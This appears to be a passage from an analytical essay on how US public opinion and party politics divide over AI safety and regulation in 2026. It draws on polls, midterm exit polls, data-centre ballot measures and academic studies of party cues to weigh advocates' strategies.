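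The gap between the parties depends heavily on the question asked. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" and offered safety or innovation. Its one-page summary does not name the polling firm. Later that month, the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

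| Poll (2026) | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, September | Put safety before innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Navigator Research, October | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| AP-NORC (Labow), September | Think AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| *Trump and AI*, September | Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | 86% | 18% | 68 points |

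Democratic and Republican voters seem to differ less over whether AI is dangerous than over what they would give up to make it safer. Hardly anyone chooses innovation over safety when the question mentions no drawback, but a Politico poll in September did mention one. As Goddard (2026) notes in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead of China. AP-NORC likewise found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but that they disagreed about competing with other countries and protecting the environment.

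The largest gap in the table is over Trump's handling of AI policy, but even there 42 per cent of Republicans were not sure. Forty per cent approved, compared with 77 per cent who approved of his performance as president.

Support for regulating AI has risen six points since December 2025 in Navigator's polls. The issue's importance to the public has risen faster. In December, 7 per cent of Americans put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, and by October 21 per cent did, compared with 61 per cent for inflation.

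Comparisons with older polls are rougher because pollsters asked different questions. In the June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 75 per cent of each party chose a careful approach over a race. On the closest question from September 2026, 80 per cent of Democrats and 73 per cent of Republicans chose the comparable answer. These results can't establish that a partisan gap opened between the two polls, but if one did, it was small.

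### The November exit poll

In NBC News's exit poll for the midterm elections, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial (23 per cent) or major (33 per cent) factor in their vote for Congress. Lundry (2026) notes in *Data Center Doldrums* that about 90 per cent said the same about government corruption and about the cost of living, and 74 per cent said it about the war in Iran.

Far fewer people chose AI when pollsters asked for their single most important issue. In a TrueDot.ai survey of 1,952 registered voters, 3 per cent named data centres. OpenAI paid for that survey and had reason to welcome a low number, but other pollsters reported similarly low figures. NBC's pre-election poll also found 3 per cent, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The head of Cygnal, a Republican firm, said that AI drove 1 per cent of votes, according to Mills's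 *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

TrueDot also tested the effect of the question's wording. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33 per cent said "a lot" or "some". If the same initial question had reduced NBC's figure by the same proportion, about 32 per cent of voters would have called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

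Data centres are also a different subject from AI safety. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centres, 23 per cent chose higher electricity bills and 15 per cent chose harm from AI. Lundry counted 47 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. Someone who voted to restrict a data centre may have had no opinion about whether its owner should publish a safety plan.

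Most voters in both parties opposed data centres, but the issue moved few votes from one party to the other. In a CBS News exit poll that Lundry cites, 87 per cent of Democrats and 62 per cent of Republicans opposed having one in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents voted Democratic, but most of the Republicans among them still voted Republican. Climate Power, a campaign group, publicised a figure more favourable to Democrats, a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)). Such an advantage gains a party few votes if the other party's voters agree with it on the issue but vote as usual.

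### Choosing between policies

An ordinary poll lets people approve of safety, innovation and government oversight one at a time. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people choose. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Respondents saw pairs of made-up proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal had three features:

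- its aim was either innovation or safety;
- either the government or technology companies would be in charge;
- it would apply either nationally or internationally.

A respondent might have to choose between a national safety policy run by companies and an international innovation policy run by governments. Because the features varied from pair to pair, Lundgren and Tallberg could work out how much each one mattered. People chose safety proposals about 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. That was roughly four times the effect of either of the other features. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety, and they also preferred government to company control.

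Whether people placed themselves on the left or the right made no difference to these choices, or to their general support for regulation. This is weak evidence about Democrats and Republicans, because the comparison pooled all seven countries and Americans made up only a seventh of the sample. If American conservatives had chosen safety 7 points less often than American liberals, and no other country had shown a difference, the pooled gap would have been about 1 point.

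Party can also matter where ideology doesn't. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a June 2023 telephone survey that asked 1,506 people in Germany whether there should be legal requirements for AI. Support depended strongly on which party people intended to vote for. The studies also differ in their questions and dates, so the contrast is only suggestive.

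### Are politicians more divided than voters?

Politicians in Washington are probably more divided by party over AI safety than voters are, though nobody appears to have asked both groups the same questions. Only one of the five named sponsors of the main federal proposals is a Republican, a far more lopsided split than the 74 to 61 in Navigator's poll. But sponsoring a bill, unlike answering a poll, exposes a politician to pressure from the president. In New York, where Republican legislators had less to fear, most Republican state senators voted for the RAISE Act.

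Elected Republicans also disagree among themselves. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *The Devil You Know* that Republicans in Congress leaned more towards the populist case against AI than Trump's technology advisers did, because they had to win elections. Lundgren and Tallberg found that "elite" respondents, meaning well-educated, well-paid people in professional or managerial jobs rather than politicians, cared somewhat less about safety than other people.

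### Silence and the example of climate change

Advocates who fear polarisation want to protect the support they have among Republicans. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* describes a hypothetical astronomer who discovers an asteroid that may hit the Earth, then spends her spare time posting about zoning reform. People would start to wonder how worried she really was. The essay accepts that AI safety is political, since it requires laws and treaties, but argues that advocates should drop "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration or the Middle East, and recruit champions in both parties.

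Taking sides can expose advocates to accusations of bias, as when the Foundation for Freedom Online complained about the METR chief executive's views on open borders. Advocates' credibility is also worth protecting. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 per cent chose independent experts, compared with 33 per cent for a new federal agency and 21 per cent for AI companies.

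However, staying silent on unrelated issues would not stop determined opponents. The White House memo on effective altruism listed abortion and veganism without tying either to Amodei, so his silence on them did not help. In its main example, climate change, the essay blames activists for taking up unrelated causes, but it also says that threatened industries spent decades presenting climate policy as left-wing. If the industries did the most to make climate policy partisan, activists would have changed little by avoiding those causes.

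Research on party cues, the signals voters take from politicians, offers another explanation. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Americans that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative alternative. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position they heard was his, and less knowledgeable people were among the most likely to follow. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared news coverage of climate change with opinion polls and found that Republicans had become more sceptical largely in reaction to messages from Democratic politicians, rather than by following their own leaders.

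Both results should worry safety advocates. A Democratic champion could put Republicans off AI safety, and Trump could talk them out of their concern. So far, most Republicans remain concerned. In the two days after Trump's "hoax" post of 14 September, 73 per cent still put safety first, and later that month 54 per cent told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Without answers to the same questions from early September, it is unclear whether those figures had dropped. Republicans also opposed data centres that Trump had praised. But people can see a data centre and read their electricity bills, whereas most have to rely on what others tell them about an AI escaping control. Opinion on that danger could therefore more easily divide by party, as it has on climate change.

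Voters might not divide exactly along party lines. One reader of the asteroid essay pointed out that prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, are split almost evenly over climate action. The reader suggested that AI safety may instead divide nationalists from internationalists, and the Politico poll's result on China fits that prediction.

### The case for partisan champions

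In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, Garrison (2026) argues that AI safety is so popular that its advocates are wrong to fear partisan allies. He thinks taking up a popular cause improves a politician's image without hurting the cause. Trump retreated on tariffs and on his deployment of federal agents in Minneapolis after fierce partisan criticism, because the policies were unpopular and the criticism hurt him. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which record the number plates of passing cars, many right-wingers agreed with him while insulting him. Garrison also wants donors to fund right-wing groups that worry about AI, and expects few of these groups to refuse money from a donor who also funds the left.

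The tariff example supports the argument less than it seems to, because tariffs had alarmed investors and the markets were pushing Trump in the same direction as his critics. A pause in AI development would probably hurt share prices, and Garrison concedes that it will be exceedingly difficult to get Trump to do something he thinks is bad for the stock market. The argument also requires an issue to be both prominent and popular, and in October AI was still far less prominent than inflation.

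November's results are mixed too. Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. The magazine suggests that candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, which made it hard to stand out on the issue.

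It's also unclear whether voters see AI as a Democratic issue. Rasmussen gave Democrats a significant advantage on it, but in the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Attacking his record may therefore work better than asking people to trust his opponents.

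### Allies on the left and the right

Some advocates want to join the left outright. In the discussion of the asteroid essay, one commenter argued that safety-minded people had been "allergic to the left" and so lacked its suspicion of profit. They could have campaigned against AI companies but went to work for them, and the companies then raced one another. The left could also supply unions and experienced campaigners, which a movement of researchers lacks.

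The essay's author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam. People who believe that can still oppose data centres, but they have little reason to push for rules on models they think don't work. In a comment on Transformer, a reader objected that a purely left-wing movement won't influence a right-wing administration. Trump will be president until January 2029, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of both houses. *The current AI strategic landscape*, by a writer who has spent a lifetime campaigning for economic equality and lower emissions, predicts that a fight against corporations and government together will be slow at best. That would be too slow for someone who thinks dangerous systems are a few years away.

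Advocates could instead reach out to conservatives. In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, AE Studio recommends explaining the technology to Republicans before asking them for anything. In meetings before the 2024 election, its staff also pointed to poor security at the big laboratories and to Chinese theft. AE Studio says that once people understood the danger, they began proposing remedies themselves, including more money for the AI Safety Institute. It wants genuine conservatives to do this work, not people pretending to be conservative.

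It described Trump as probably sympathetic because he had called powerful AI frightening, but two years later he was calling the danger a hoax. The argument about China can backfire. AE Studio says America must be first to build advanced AI that stays under control, but a voter who hears mainly that America must be first has a reason to oppose any slowdown.

Working with conservatives also attracts suspicion. Humans First recruited a correspondent from Bannon's *War Room* programme as a co-founder, yet The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls the group a "censorship vehicle" that the effective altruist left built and disguised. The censorship accusation seems inconsistent with the group's protests against data centres. Questions about who founded and funds the group are fair, and it could ease suspicion by publishing the answers.

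### A bargain with the tech right

In late 2025, Leicht proposed a deal in which the tech right would accept safety rules for frontier companies and advocates would accept federal preemption of state AI laws. He thought the tech right was weaker than it looked because it brought Trump money and expertise but few voters. That gave it the most influence on subjects the public ignored, and the public was starting to pay attention to AI. He also thought Sacks attacked safety advocates more than he attacked people who disliked technology altogether because those people included powerful Republicans, while the party had no effective altruists to offend.

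Leicht warned advocates against celebrating the tech right's decline. He expected populists with a poor grasp of AI to replace it. He also thought the tech right's presence kept Republicans divided, which gave outsiders room to negotiate.

The first part of that forecast has not held up well so far. After Sacks left the White House, officials worried about cyberattacks gained influence, rather than populists. Advocates got a voluntary review of new models without giving up state laws. But the same officials imposed the abrupt export controls on Anthropic, so Leicht could still say that policy became less predictable.

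Advocates could have taken a similar deal in 2026, when a draft bill offered real safety gains in return for preempting many state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, as Leicht recounts in *The Flood*, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Lori Trahan, the Democratic congresswoman behind it. Leicht complains that the advertisements ignored the bill's safety measures and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. That criticism is fair, but the groups had a reasonable case for refusing the deal. Three large states had frontier AI laws by the end of July, so advocates would have given up much more by accepting preemption than when Leicht first proposed the trade.

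A bargain of this kind is also the only strategy that advocates can't easily combine with the others. Different groups can court unions and churches at the same time, and Garrison would fund both. But populists in both parties want to keep state laws, so advocates who traded those laws away would lose the support of Republicans such as Marsha Blackburn and many Democrats.
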